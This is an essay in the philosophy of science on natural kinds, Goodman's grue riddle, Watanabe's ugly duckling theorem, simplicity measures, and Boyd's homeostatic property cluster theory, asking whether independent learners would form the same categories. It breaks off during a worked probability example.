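# Natural kinds, homeostatic property clusters, and whether independent learners would form the same categories

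## What is a natural kind, and what would it mean for learners to converge?

A natural kind is a category whose members belong together because of how the world is, and not only because someone chose to group them. Gold is the standard example. Robins are a more contested one, since philosophers disagree about whether biological species qualify, but robins share many features that no person arranged, including their build, diet, song and way of nesting. By contrast, the category of animals born on a Tuesday has clear membership, but its members have nothing in common except the day they were born and whatever all animals share.

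Philosophers of science have long tried to explain the difference. One influential explanation is that causes in the world keep certain groups of properties together, and good categories track those groups. If so, it seems to follow that learners who never met should arrive at much the same categories, because they would all be tracking the same groups. Whether it does follow is harder to settle and depends on what "the same categories" means.

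### Some terms, and a sunflower

*Natural Kinds* (Brzović 2018) uses the sunflower to illustrate what a good category does, and the same example can help define some terms. A property is a feature that a thing can have or lack, such as a large yellow flower head, a tall stem or broad rough leaves. A category is a way of grouping things, and its extension is the set of things that fall under it. The extension of "sunflower" includes every sunflower, even those nobody has seen. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A gardener whose sunflowers have done well in full sun and moist, well-drained soil expects next year's to do well there too, and is usually right. A category is projectible if its observed instances support such predictions about the rest.

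"Animal born on a Tuesday" has as definite a membership as "sunflower", but it is not projectible. If the first hundred Tuesday-born animals someone examines are all nocturnal, that is no reason to expect the next one to be, unless all hundred were bats, in which case the inference depends on the category "bat".

Khalidi (2024), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Natural Kinds*, uses "category" for a concept and "kind" for the grouping in the world that the concept may or may not capture. His example of an uninformative category is "round and green things", which covers Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. A learner who knows that something belongs to this category knows only that it is round and green. A learner who knows that something is water, a dog or a hurricane can infer properties beyond those used to classify it.

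Despite the name, a natural kind can include things made by people, so vitamin C from a laboratory belongs to the same kind as vitamin C from a lemon. Categories that people invented can also share a mark of natural kinds, usefulness for prediction. Marriage is a convention, yet Khalidi points out that unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, none of which is part of the definition of being married. Usefulness for prediction usually goes with another mark of natural kinds, independence from human choices, but marriage is useful for prediction without being independent of those choices. Usefulness for prediction matters more to whether learners would form the same categories, since a learner has a reason to look for whatever helps it predict.

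### Essences and their difficulties

The older debate was about essences, meaning whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. John Locke (1690), in *Of the Names of Substances*, distinguished two types. The nominal essence of gold is the idea people attach to the word, such as a yellow body of a certain weight that a smith can hammer and melt. The real essence is the hidden constitution of its parts, on which those qualities depend. Locke thought people cannot see this constitution, so they sort things by their ideas of them, and those ideas differ. Children call anything with the shining yellow colour gold, while others add qualities such as weight and malleability. He concluded that the mind, not nature, makes the sorts of things, because people's ideas could not vary if nature made them.

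Locke argues from the failure of people's definitions to converge, but this proves less than he supposed. A child and a goldsmith define gold differently, but they would sort most lumps of metal the same way, because the qualities in the two definitions usually occur together. Locke partly conceded this. "Nobody joins the voice of a sheep with the shape of a horse", he wrote, since people copy combinations that they find in nature, but he denied that the boundaries between kinds are also set by nature.

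In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill made the number of shared properties the test of a natural kind. White things share only their whiteness and whatever depends on it, whereas generations of investigators had not exhausted the properties common to all samples of sulphur or of phosphorus, and Mill saw no reason to think they ever would. He allowed that naming a class is always a human act, but he thought a classifier who ignored a difference this deep would defeat the purpose of classifying.

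Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea of hidden constitutions in the 1970s, this time as something that science could discover. On the essentialist view that grew out of their work, a kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, and a metal that looked just like gold but had another atomic number would not be gold. In his best-known argument, Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but Putnam held that their word refers to something different from ours, because the liquid's makeup, not the description in people's heads, determines what the word refers to. Two communities can therefore agree on every description and still have categories that cover different things,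 so a fair test of whether their categories converge has to show both communities the same things. If both liquids were shown side by side, chemists from either planet could tell them apart, while everyone else would treat them as the same.

Essentialism suits the chemical elements. An atom with seventeen protons is chlorine, one with eighteen is argon, and there is nothing in between. It suits biology badly, because no trait is reliably present in all the members of a species and absent from everything else, and if biologists did find one, mutation or drift could remove it. People don't reliably apply everyday words by essence either. In experiments that the psychologist Barbara Malt published in 1994, described by Khalidi, adults did not count tea as water even though they judged it to be almost entirely H2O, but they did count sewer water, which they thought contained much less. By then,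 problems with biological species had already led Richard Boyd and others to propose that many kinds are clusters of properties, held together by causal mechanisms, in which no single property is indispensable.

### Three positions on where categories come from

Realism about kinds is the view that whether a category is natural does not depend on any categoriser. Alexander Bird and Emma Tobin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), distinguish a weak form, the view that there are natural divisions between things, from a strong form, the view that kinds are entities over and above their members. The weak form is at issue here, because two learners could both come to tell gold from silver whether or not goldness exists as a further entity.

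Conventionalists hold that people choose their categories and that other choices would have been just as correct. Some say only that science is unlikely to find nature's divisions, while others say that nature has none.

Pluralists hold that the same things can be classified in several equally legitimate ways, even when the classifications cut across one another. An ecologist may group fungi, worms and certain bacteria together because they all feed on decaying matter, while a taxonomist puts them far apart, and a pluralist accepts both groupings. Many pluralists are also realists, who think that more than one classification can reflect real divisions in nature. In Brzović's illustration, butchers in one country produce T-bone steaks and butchers in another do not, but both may be cutting at real joints.

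These positions lead to different expectations about independent learners. A realist who thinks there is one correct classification should expect competent learners to form the same categories. A pluralist should expect their categories to overlap, and to overlap more when the learners have similar goals. A strong conventionalist has no reason to expect agreement unless the learners have similar bodies or a common history.

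### What would count as convergence

A learner is independent if it did not get its categories, directly or through its training data, from the learners it is compared with. A child who learns the word "robin" from her parents is not independent of them, and a neural network that learned to classify photographs from labels people wrote is not independent of people. Two peoples who have had no contact for thousands of years are independent of each other in this sense, even though their eyes work the same way.

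That last case matters because agreement can have more than one cause. Some researchers claim that people in different cultures recognise the same basic emotions, such as fear and anger. Brzović gives two readings of findings like this. The categories may be objective ones that any rational investigator would eventually discover, or the human mind may make those groupings stand out. Evidence from humans alone can hardly decide between these readings, since all humans have the same kind of mind. Agreement between learners built very differently would be more informative.

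Convergence, or agreement between independent learners, also comes in degrees. It is strong if the learners sort things into the same groups, and weak if they sort differently but each one's categories can be translated into the other's. For example, one farmer might divide cattle into male and female and, separately, into grown and young, while a neighbour has only four words, for cows, bulls, heifer calves and bull calves. Their groups differ, but each farmer's categories can be translated into the other's without loss. The neighbour's "bull" means what the first farmer calls grown and male, and the first farmer's "male" covers the neighbour's bulls and bull calves.

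Translation can also work in only one direction. A physicist who distinguishes the three isotopes of hydrogen can recover the chemist's category by grouping them together, but a chemist who sorts only by the number of protons cannot recover the isotopes. This falls short of even weak convergence, though the two scientists need not disagree. Weak convergence does not guarantee that learners expect the same things, because two learners can translate all of each other's words and still generalise from different categories.

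Learners can agree on the central cases of a category and still disagree about its boundaries. Two ornithologists may classify every ordinary robin the same way but disagree about a hybrid. Locke wrote that people asked whether a severely malformed newborn is a man will give different answers. He took this to show that nature had set no precise boundary, and he may well have been right about living things. But a category without a precise boundary can still have clear central cases. The distinction between central and boundary cases hardly arises for chemical elements, because no atom is intermediate between two elements.

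Finally, learners may agree with one another without agreeing with humans, and whether they agree with humans can depend on which humans we compare them with. Jewellers sell as jade what mineralogists recognise as two distinct minerals. Many biologists no longer regard reptiles as a natural group, though zoos and most people still use the word. A learner with no category for reptiles would therefore agree with those biologists but not with most people.

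### The convergence argument

The reasoning that leads from the structure of the world to shared categories has five steps:

1. Properties cluster: some of them occur together more often than chance would have it.
2. Causal mechanisms sustain the clusters, so that the properties go on occurring together in cases that nobody has yet examined.
3. Categories that match the clusters support induction.
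4. Learners who need induction find those categories.
5. Human beings needed induction, and they found those categories too.

If all five steps hold, independent learners should share many of their categories with one another and with people. Any one step can fail even if the others hold.

Properties may not cluster everywhere. Locke thought that living things differ by such small degrees that there are no gaps between species. Where that is so, a learner has no natural place to end one category and begin the next.

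Even when properties cluster, they may have no common cause, or the cluster may have different causes in different cases. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes Hilary Kornblith's 1993 summary of Boyd's idea, in which the properties of a kind "work to maintain and reinforce each other". Neurosyphilis has something like the unity that step 2 requires, because a single bacterium causes its psychiatric symptoms. For most psychiatric diagnoses, researchers have found no such common pathway, and people with the same diagnosis may be ill for different reasons.

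A category can match a cluster that has a real cause and still be a poor basis for a particular prediction. All dogs share an ancestry, which explains much of their similarity, but knowing that a Siberian husky has a double coat helps little in predicting another dog's coat. Step 3 therefore holds for some predictions and fails for others, even within one category.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which can fail in several ways. A learner may lack access to the properties that matter, like the blind man sorting things by colour in Locke's comparison. The evidence may fit rival categories equally well, as Nelson Goodman illustrated with his invented predicate "grue". Learners may also want to predict different things. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) read Boyd as treating kinds as a joint product of human classificatory interests and the state of nature, and on that reading a learner with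 different interests could be right to form different categories. Finally, some realists think that nature contains more kinds than humans have words for, in which case two learners could each pick out real kinds but have few of them in common.

The human record on step 5 is uneven. Physicians once sorted people by the four humours and accepted hysteria as a diagnosis, and chemists once recognised a substance called phlogisticated air. Later investigators dropped all three categories because they did not predict or explain what they should have. Other human categories have lasted for reasons that have little to do with induction, such as being convenient for cooks. If the first four steps hold but step 5 fails, learners could agree closely with one another and still not sort things as people do.

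## Why does the evidence not favour green over grue?

Step 4 of the convergence argument is that learners who need induction will find the categories that support it. They would have to find these categories by examining cases, but in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to doubt that cases are enough. He discussed an invented predicate, "grue", which fits every emerald anyone has seen as well as "green" does but leads to a different expectation about emeralds nobody has seen yet.

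David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that past regularities cannot by themselves justify predictions. Goodman set that problem aside. He noticed that people extend some generalisations to new cases but not others, even when the same observations fit both, and asked what distinguishes the two groups. He called this question the new riddle of induction.

### The emerald case

Let t be a future time, such as the end of 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if no one does and it is green.

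Suppose a miner has dug up a thousand emeralds, all of them green. Since t has not arrived, she examined them all before t, so they are all grue as well. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" therefore each have a thousand positive instances and no counterexamples. But an emerald that stays underground until 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. More digging before t cannot help her choose, because each new green stone is an instance of both generalisations.

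Any property could replace blue in the definition of grue. For example, a predicate could be true of things examined before t if they are green, and of all other things if they weigh a tonne. Carl Hempel and others had hoped to define support by logical form alone, so that any F that is G supports "All Fs are G". On that definition, the miner's thousand stones would support the prediction that later emeralds will weigh a tonne. Goodman saw that they would also support every other prediction about later emeralds.

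Many retellings define a thing as grue if it is green before t and blue afterwards. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, warns that this is not the original definition and that some solutions work only against this colour-changing version. On that version, a grue emerald in a drawer would have to turn blue at midnight, and one could fairly object that nothing would cause it to. On Goodman's definition, no stone has to change colour. If all emeralds are grue, the miner's emeralds stay green, and the ones nobody had reached by the end of 2030 were blue all along.

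### The symmetry between green and grue

Most people's first reaction is that "grue" is contrived, since its definition mentions a time and that of "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap made a careful version of this reply in the 1940s, proposing to limit induction to predicates that do not mention particular times or places. Goodman answered that what a definition mentions depends on which words the speaker starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a thing as green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. To that speaker, "green" looks contrived because its definition mentions a time. Appeals to simplicity fail in the same way, because "All emeralds are grue" is short in one vocabulary and long in the other.

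The two speakers can translate each other perfectly, and until t they sort every examined stone into the same groups, but they disagree about what the miner will find in 2031. Weak convergence requires only that learners can translate each other's categories, so learners can converge in this sense and still make opposite predictions.

The rest of science weakens the symmetry between green and grue. Green things reflect light of certain wavelengths, and emeralds get their colour from traces of metals such as chromium. Someone who accepted ordinary optics and chemistry but expected grue emeralds would have to explain why a stone's colour varies with the date when somebody first examines it. The grue speaker could restore the symmetry by rewriting optics and chemistry in matching terms, but if the rewriting went far enough, the two speakers would be describing the same facts in different words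 and would have nothing left to disagree about. Goodman's case is therefore hardest to answer for a learner with little background knowledge, which is a problem for the convergence argument because every learner starts that way.

### Entrenchment

Goodman appealed to the record of past predictions. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate with the same extension, to generalise from observed cases to new ones. When two conflicting generalisations fit the evidence equally well, but one uses a much better entrenched predicate, we should reject the other. People have generalised about green things for thousands of years and hardly ever about grue things, so we should expect new emeralds to be green. The French word *vert* is equally entrenched, because it applies to the same things as "green".

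Suppose one community has always generalised with "green" and another with "grue". Before t, their predictions about emeralds have been equally successful. If both follow Goodman's rule, the first will expect green emeralds in 2031 and the second will expect blue ones, and the rule gives no ground for calling either community unreasonable. The first green emerald found after t would refute the grue speakers' prediction, but too late to help them make the right one.

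Entrenchment can therefore explain why people with a common history agree, but not why peoples without one would, since it takes each people's record as given. It also gives no guidance to the first people to generalise, when no predicate had a record. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds that it is unclear how to measure entrenchment. Someone can repeat a kitchen experiment thousands of times a day, and Goodman's theory does not settle whether those repetitions count for as much as one experiment at the CERN particle laboratory that took twenty years to prepare. Worse, an old theory with many patches would be better entrenched than a simple and accurate new one, but scientists do not choose theories that way.

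### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s implies that two emeralds have no more properties in common than an emerald and a duck, if every way of grouping things counts as a property. On that assumption, a learner with no history could not discover that emeralds resemble one another by counting the properties they share.

Given n objects, we can treat each subset of them as a property, namely the property of belonging to that subset. Any two of the objects then have the same number of properties in common, 2^(n−2), because a subset containing both can either include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects.

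An example with three birds shows this. The first duckling is yellow and hatched first, the second is yellow and hatched later, and the cygnet, the "ugly duckling", is grey and hatched later. There are 2^3 = 8 possible groups of these birds, including the empty one, and each can be described using only colour and order of hatching.

| Group | A description that fits exactly this group |
|---|---|
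| no bird | yellow all over and grey all over |
| first duckling | hatched first |
| second duckling | yellow and hatched later |
| cygnet | grey |
| both ducklings | yellow |
| first duckling and cygnet | hatched first or grey |
| second duckling and cygnet | hatched later |
| all three | yellow or grey |

The two ducklings share two properties, "yellow" and "yellow or grey". The first duckling and the cygnet also share two, "hatched first or grey" and "yellow or grey". The second duckling and the cygnet share two as well, so every pair shares 2^(3−2) = 2 properties. By this count, the cygnet is as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other.

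Counting shared absences as well does not make any pair of objects more similar than another. By the same reasoning, 2^(n−2) subsets contain neither of the two objects, so any two objects agree on half of all the properties and differ on the other half. A learner searching such a collection for clusters of similar things would therefore find none.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, treats this result as absurd and asks which assumption to reject. One option is a sparse conception of properties, which counts only some groupings as genuine properties and would presumably exclude "hatched first or grey". Another is to keep all the groupings but give some more weight. This may be too permissive, because weights can produce any degrees of similarity we choose. We give each subset of two objects a weight equal to the similarity we want between them, and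 give every other subset no weight. Adding up the weights of the properties each pair shares then yields those similarities. So the theorem allows a learner to find some things more alike than others, but the difference has to come from the list of properties or the weights.

Like "grue", "hatched first or grey" looks odd because it joins two groups that we would normally keep apart. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, classed Goodman's emerald and his own duckling as examples of a single type of relativity, with its source in logic and language, and proved a general theorem that covers both. But the two examples raise problems for different steps of the convergence argument. Goodman's riddle is about whether evidence can favour one category over another (step 4). The duckling bears on whether there are clusters to find at all (step 1), because "properties cluster" has a definite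 meaning only when we have said which properties we are counting.

### How the miner got her sample

Several philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with grue without dividing predicates into good and bad ones. In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed that the problem is that whether a thing is grue depends partly on whether it has been examined. If nobody had examined one of the miner's green emeralds, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, because an unexamined green stone is bleen. Similarly, a diner who has seen only red lobsters should not conclude that all lobsters are red, since cooking made those ones red. On this view, inferring that all emeralds are grue is an unusual case of a common statistical mistake, generalising from a sample without allowing for how it was obtained.

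Philosophers who accept this diagnosis disagree about what the learner needs. According to *Counterfactuals and Grue*, Jackson appealed to our knowledge of these facts about what would have happened, Alfred Schramm and Samir Okasha required only that we believe them, and Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), appealed to their truth.

A grue speaker thinks that unexamined emeralds are blue, and so would say that if the miner had missed this stone, it would have been blue and therefore still grue. When learners are independent of one another, it matters whether such a counterfactual must be true or only believed. If belief is enough, both speakers generalise correctly by their own standards, and we again have two communities that generalise differently. If it must be true, the green speaker is right and the grue speaker is wrong, but neither can establish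 this by examining more stones before t. Nor can they easily appeal to an independent test of what would have happened, because, as Scorzato notes, Goodman thought that the problem of counterfactuals and the new riddle were essentially the same.

Jackson's original test also allows some bad inferences. Call something an emerose if it is either an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. Every examined emerose is green and would have been green even if unexamined, so the test allows the conclusion that all emeroses are green, even though the unexamined ones are roses. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the requirement that each sampled thing would still have been an emerose if nobody had examined it. But if we redefine an emerose as any emerald or any unexamined rose, the examined emeralds pass the new test too.

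Godfrey-Smith's version blocks this inference but also blocks good ones. He rejects a generalisation when the sampled things have the property because of some further feature that not everything in the population has. Crows are black because of melanin, which albino crows lack, so on his view a birdwatcher who had seen ten thousand black crows and no albinos could not justifiably conclude that all crows are black. That conclusion is false, but it is reasonable given her evidence.

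The approach still seems right about the original puzzle. Examining a stone does not affect its colour, and a learner who knows this has a reason to distrust grue. But the approach does not explain how a learner comes to know this.

### Measuring simplicity

Algorithmic information theory gives an exact measure of simplicity that at first seems independent of anyone's vocabulary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long gets a starting weight of roughly 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight.

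The length of the shortest program depends on the machine's built-in instructions. Switching machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed constant, which hardly matters for very long strings but can determine whether green or grue is favoured. Suppose that on a machine with built-in instructions for green and blue, the grue hypothesis takes 20 bits more than the green one. The odds in favour of green are then 2^20, or about a million, to one. On a machine with built-in instructions for grue and bleen, the same odds could favour grue. Both hypotheses predict the miner's stones equally well before t, so nothing she finds before then will change the odds on either machine.

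Solomonoff's theory does better in the long run. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, reports proofs that its predictions converge rapidly on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data, and this holds for either machine. But he also lists grue among the problems that need a fuller treatment. Choosing a machine raises the same problem as Goodman's choice of which words to start with, and Hutter calls the identification of "natural" Turing machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

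Computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, suggests that this worry is real but limited. A grue speaker who wants to talk about green things can define "green" once. The definition adds a fixed amount to the length of a hypothesis, which may matter in a small problem but is negligible in a large enough theory. A difference in expressive power would be much more serious than a difference in vocabulary. A learner who lacks differential equations, for instance, might need an enormous table to express what can be stated briefly with Newton's laws, and no short list of definitions would close the gap.

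That is a good reason not to expect mature sciences to diverge because of their vocabularies. It helps less with a learner's early categories, because whether to expect green or grue emeralds is a small problem. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning from examples shows where the difficulty remains. Suppose a learner considers a finite class of H hypotheses, one of which is true, and sees m examples drawn at random. If m is at least (1/ε) ln(H/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class that fits all the examples will correctly predict at least a fraction 1 − ε of further cases. With a thousand hypotheses, and with ε and δ both at 0.01, about 1,150 examples are enough.

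The result holds whatever the hypotheses are called, but only if further cases come from the same source as the examples. The grue problem arises when that condition fails. If all the examples come from before t, green and grue both fit them, and the guarantee holds for both, because they give the same answer for every stone from that period. The guarantee does not cover stones from after t, such as those from 2031.

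### What a learner can measure directly

Scorzato (2025) starts from the fact that we can choose our words more freely than we can choose what our instruments detect. A single measurement of a room's temperature gives a value with a margin of error, such as 20 degrees give or take one, and never "either about 20 or about 30". Scorzato therefore requires the margin of error of any direct measurement to be convex, meaning that it includes everything between any two of its points. Peter Gärdenfors had earlier proposed that all natural properties are convex regions in a space of qualities, but Scorzato applies the requirement only to quantities that a theory treats as directly measurable.

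Suppose the miner digs up a green emerald very close to midnight at the end of 2030, and her clock is accurate to a minute. In terms of colour and time, her measurement is a single region, green at some moment within that minute. In terms of grue and bleen, it splits into two regions, because the stone is grue if the moment was before midnight and bleen if it was after. A single region covering both would include combinations that her measurement ruled out. Detecting grue directly with the accuracy of a colorimeter and a clock would require a new measurable quantity, and a theory that includes it is more complicated. Scorzato therefore measures a theory's complexity by its shortest formulation among those that keep the same things measurable with the same precision, so inventing a word for a theory cannot make it count as simple.

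Goodman's original definition also creates a practical difficulty that the colour-changing version avoids. A jeweller who finds an emerald in 2040 can see that it is green, but she cannot tell whether it is grue or bleen unless someone recorded when it was first examined.

This reply seems the most promising, because it gives a physical reason for treating green and grue differently. But Scorzato aims only to describe how scientists choose between theories, and declines to argue that the theories they choose are more likely to be true. The requirement also doesn't determine where green ends, since any unbroken band of wavelengths is convex. Two learners could put the border between blue and green in quite different places and both satisfy it. And it favours the same quantities for two learners only if they can measure the same things. Scorzato thinks scientists can always find a common set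 of measurable quantities for rival theories of the same subject, but those scientists are human, so they have similar senses and can share their instruments.

### What learners need to have in common

Two learners who start with different properties, or weight the same properties differently, can see identical evidence and form different categories without either making a mistake. To explain why independent learners converge, we therefore have to explain why they would start with similar properties and weights. The match can be approximate, because learners can lose small differences as evidence accumulates and can recover from a bad vocabulary by defining better words. But it is not enough to say that the world contains clusters, because in Watanabe's count, whether the same three birds form a cluster depends on which of their properties we include.

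W. V. Quine traced the common starting point to learners' innate sense of similarity, which he thought natural selection had shaped. Boyd traced it to the causes that make some properties occur together in the world. Quine's answer would most naturally cover creatures with a similar evolutionary past, while Boyd's could in principle cover any learner that those causes affect.

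## What is a homeostatic property cluster, and how does it support induction?

Richard Boyd first set out his theory of kinds in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), an essay about ethics. He argued there that moral judgments are true or false largely independently of anyone's opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is a fairly reliable way to find out which are true. James Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, calls the essay the classic manifesto of Cornell Realism, a school of moral philosophy named after the university where Boyd taught.

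Two objections to moral realism led Boyd to write about kinds. If goodness is a real property, it should presumably have a definition, just as water is defined as H2O, but nobody has found a plausible one. Some moral questions also seem to have no answer, even in principle. Boyd replied that respectable scientific categories raise the same difficulties. Biologists cannot give necessary and sufficient conditions for belonging to a species, and some organisms fall between species however much we learn about them. He suggested that goodness might be similar, and could consist of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. These support one another when people have them in balance, and mutual respect, democratic politics and access to education help to keep them together.

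Boyd's account of how a category can be natural without a strict definition drew attention apart from the question of whether he was right about goodness. He restated it in the 1990s for kinds in general.

Philosophers who studied ordinary language had already proposed that a thing falls under some terms if it has enough of the properties on a list, even if no single one is necessary. They thought that our concepts determine what goes on the list and how much each item counts. Ian Hacking concluded that people create such groupings rather than finding them in nature. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, answered that causes, not our concepts, unify many clusters of properties. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, still objected to treating categories of people as natural kinds, but he called the cluster theory the best recent contribution to the subject.

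### Boyd's eleven clauses

Boyd states his account most fully in *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999), where he gives eleven clauses about a family of properties and a term that people apply to things that have most of those properties. One example is the mallard, a common wild duck.

According to the opening clause, the properties cluster contingently, meaning that they occur together in an important number of cases although logic does not require it. Mallards, for example, have broad flat bills, webbed feet and waterproof feathers, and they feed by tipping forward in shallow water. A bird with a mallard's bill and a chicken's feet is logically possible, but we don't find such birds.

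In clause 2, Boyd attributes the clustering to what he calls, "metaphorically (sometimes literally)", a sort of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. Some of the properties may make others more likely. For example, a mallard that feeds well grows sound feathers, which keep it warm and dry enough to go on feeding. Or an underlying process may maintain all the properties at once. Boyd allows for both in the same kind.

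For species, Boyd lists several mechanisms. Interbreeding spreads genes among the populations of a species, and barriers to breeding with other species keep foreign genes out. Populations in similar places face similar pressures from natural selection. Some genes work well only in combination, which limits how much each can vary, and embryonic development limits the forms an adult can take. Animals also alter their surroundings in ways that affect which traits are useful. Ruth Millikan, in *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences*, singles out the strict requirements on any new gene entering the gene pool of a sexually reproducing species. Sex reshuffles genes in each generation, so a new gene has to work with many different combinations of the others.

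Clauses 3 and 9 are about causal importance. Together with the mechanisms, many of the properties must jointly produce effects that matter to theory or practice, and this makes the kind a natural one. A mallard's bill, feet and feathers together let it live on ponds across much of the northern hemisphere, which none of them would do alone. The requirement rules out clusters that are real but have no important effects.

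Boyd says in clauses 4 and 5 that a term such as "mallard" has no definition that is true simply because of what the word means. Some or all of the properties, with some or all of the mechanisms, make up what he calls its natural definition, and people have to discover which ones belong. How far this applies depends on what a category is for. In his 1991 paper, Boyd contrasts "gene", whose definition should contain few conventional elements because biologists use the term to predict and explain, with "fish fork", whose definition is almost entirely conventional. The definition of being legally married in New York State is partly conventional. It includes consent, which helps explain how people behave, but also more arbitrary matters, such as who counts as a properly ordained member of the clergy.

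Boyd combines this view of definitions with a theory of reference. A word refers to a kind, he argues, when causal processes tend to make what people say with it approximately true of that kind. These include reliable ways of recognising easy cases, the passing on of correct beliefs and deference to experts. Two communities can therefore define a word differently and still refer to the same kind. The child and the goldsmith in Locke's discussion of gold would both refer to gold, and two peoples would both refer to mallards even if one identified them by their calls and the other by their feathers. Comparing only the definitions of independent learners would therefore make the learners look further apart than they are.

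Boyd devotes clauses 6, 7, 8 and 10 to things that have some of the properties but not others, or in which only some of the mechanisms operate. Mallards often interbreed with American black ducks, and their offspring have a mixture of traits. Sometimes further research will show how to classify such a bird, because biologists can learn which properties and mechanisms matter most. Boyd holds that in other cases no fact or true theory would settle the question. He expected this of species in particular because, as Darwin observed, new species arise through intermediate populations.

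Boyd argues against removing the vagueness with a stricter definition, because any much stricter definition would draw distinctions that have no causal importance or ignore similarities that do. His best example, from the 1988 essay, is the term "healthy". Researchers comparing two medical treatments may have to decide which of two patients is healthier when medical theory gives no answer. They would then try to choose a rule that favoured neither treatment. A natural kind, however, is meant to favour some generalisations over others. Classifying a bird as a mallard, for example, gives us a reason to expect it to behave as other mallards have. Boyd therefore takes the researchers' attempt at neutrality as a sign that their more precise category is not a natural one.

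In clause 11 Boyd allows the cluster itself to change. He treats it as a historical object that can gain and lose properties over time, or differ from place to place, and still be the same cluster. The 1988 list lacks this clause and instead has one about possible worlds. It says that whether something with only part of the cluster belongs to the kind depends on how the mechanisms actually work, so an exactly similar thing might belong in one possible world and not in another. The later version suits species better, since a species can evolve. It also allows learners who studied mallards ten thousand years apart to list somewhat different properties and both be right about the same kind.

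Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, think variation is even more central to biological kinds than this suggests. They contrast tigers with electrons, which are all alike. Natural selection acts on the differences between tigers, so a biologist who ignored them would leave out part of what explains the species. They also point out that biology has many kinds besides species. Predators do not form a single connected whole, yet ecologists generalise about them successfully because of what predators tend to have in common.

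Stable variation within a species is harder for the homeostatic property cluster theory to accommodate. Mallard drakes have glossy green heads for most of the year and hens are mottled brown, so mallards have no plumage that most of them share. Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen object in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005) that a theory based on similarities between individuals cannot account for such lasting differences.

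### Accommodation

Boyd's explanation of why clusters support induction starts from a problem he finds in Locke. Suppose every sample of a substance so far has dissolved in acid because of its hidden structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its structure is similar. If people drew the category's boundary arbitrarily, we have no such reason, and Boyd adds that we would not even have grounds for a guess.

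In the 1999 essay he uses the colour of a sodium flame to show how a good category avoids the difficulty. Suppose a student puts table salt in a burner flame and the flame turns yellow. She gets the same colour from two or three other sodium salts and concludes that all sodium salts turn a flame yellow. She is right, although she has tested very few, because every sodium salt contains sodium atoms, which give off yellow light when heated as their electrons return to lower energy levels. Her categories match that cause even if she has never heard of electrons. If she had sorted her samples by appearance and concluded that white crystalline powders turn a flame yellow, she would have been wrong. Potassium chloride looks much like table salt but gives a lilac flame.

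Boyd's accommodation thesis is that categories support induction and explanation because they fit the causal structures on which the inferences depend. This fit, which he calls accommodation, can be partial and can improve. In his account of science, a roughly correct theory lets researchers devise roughly reliable measurements, which they use to make discoveries that improve the theory and, in turn, their measurements. Categories improve through the same process, so chemists could begin with a crude idea of sodium and refine it.

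How well a category fits depends on which inferences people want to make. For Boyd, a kind is natural relative to a "disciplinary matrix", Thomas Kuhn's term, which Boyd uses for a family of inferential practices that share a stock of concepts, whether or not it corresponds to a university department. Someone studying flames will group sodium cyanide with table salt because both contain sodium, while a toxicologist will group it with potassium cyanide because the cyanide ion in both has the same effect on the body. Both categories match real causes. Critics have charged that this makes Boyd's kinds depend on us, but people's interest in flames does not affect which salts turn a flame yellow.

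One can accept the accommodation thesis without being a realist about hidden causes. Boyd notes that empiricists could agree that categories must fit causal structure, if that means regular patterns in what we observe. He thought this agreement was a strength of his position. But the empiricist reading raises a difficulty, because every pattern observed so far fits grue as well as it fits green.

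### A cluster with four properties

We can use a small model to see how much clustering contributes to induction. Suppose the things in some region belong to two equally common groups, and each thing can have any of four properties. Each property is present with probability 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. Within a group, having one property doesn't change the chance of having another. A learner can see the properties but not the groups.

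Before the learner has seen anything, the chance that a thing has a given property is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. The chance that it has two given properties is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.41. So if the learner sees that the thing has one property, the chance that it has a second is 0.41 divided by 0.5, or 0.82. The chance that a thing has three given properties is 0.365, so seeing two raises the chance of a third to 0.365 divided by 0.41, or 0.89. Seeing three raises the chance of the fourth to just under 0.90.

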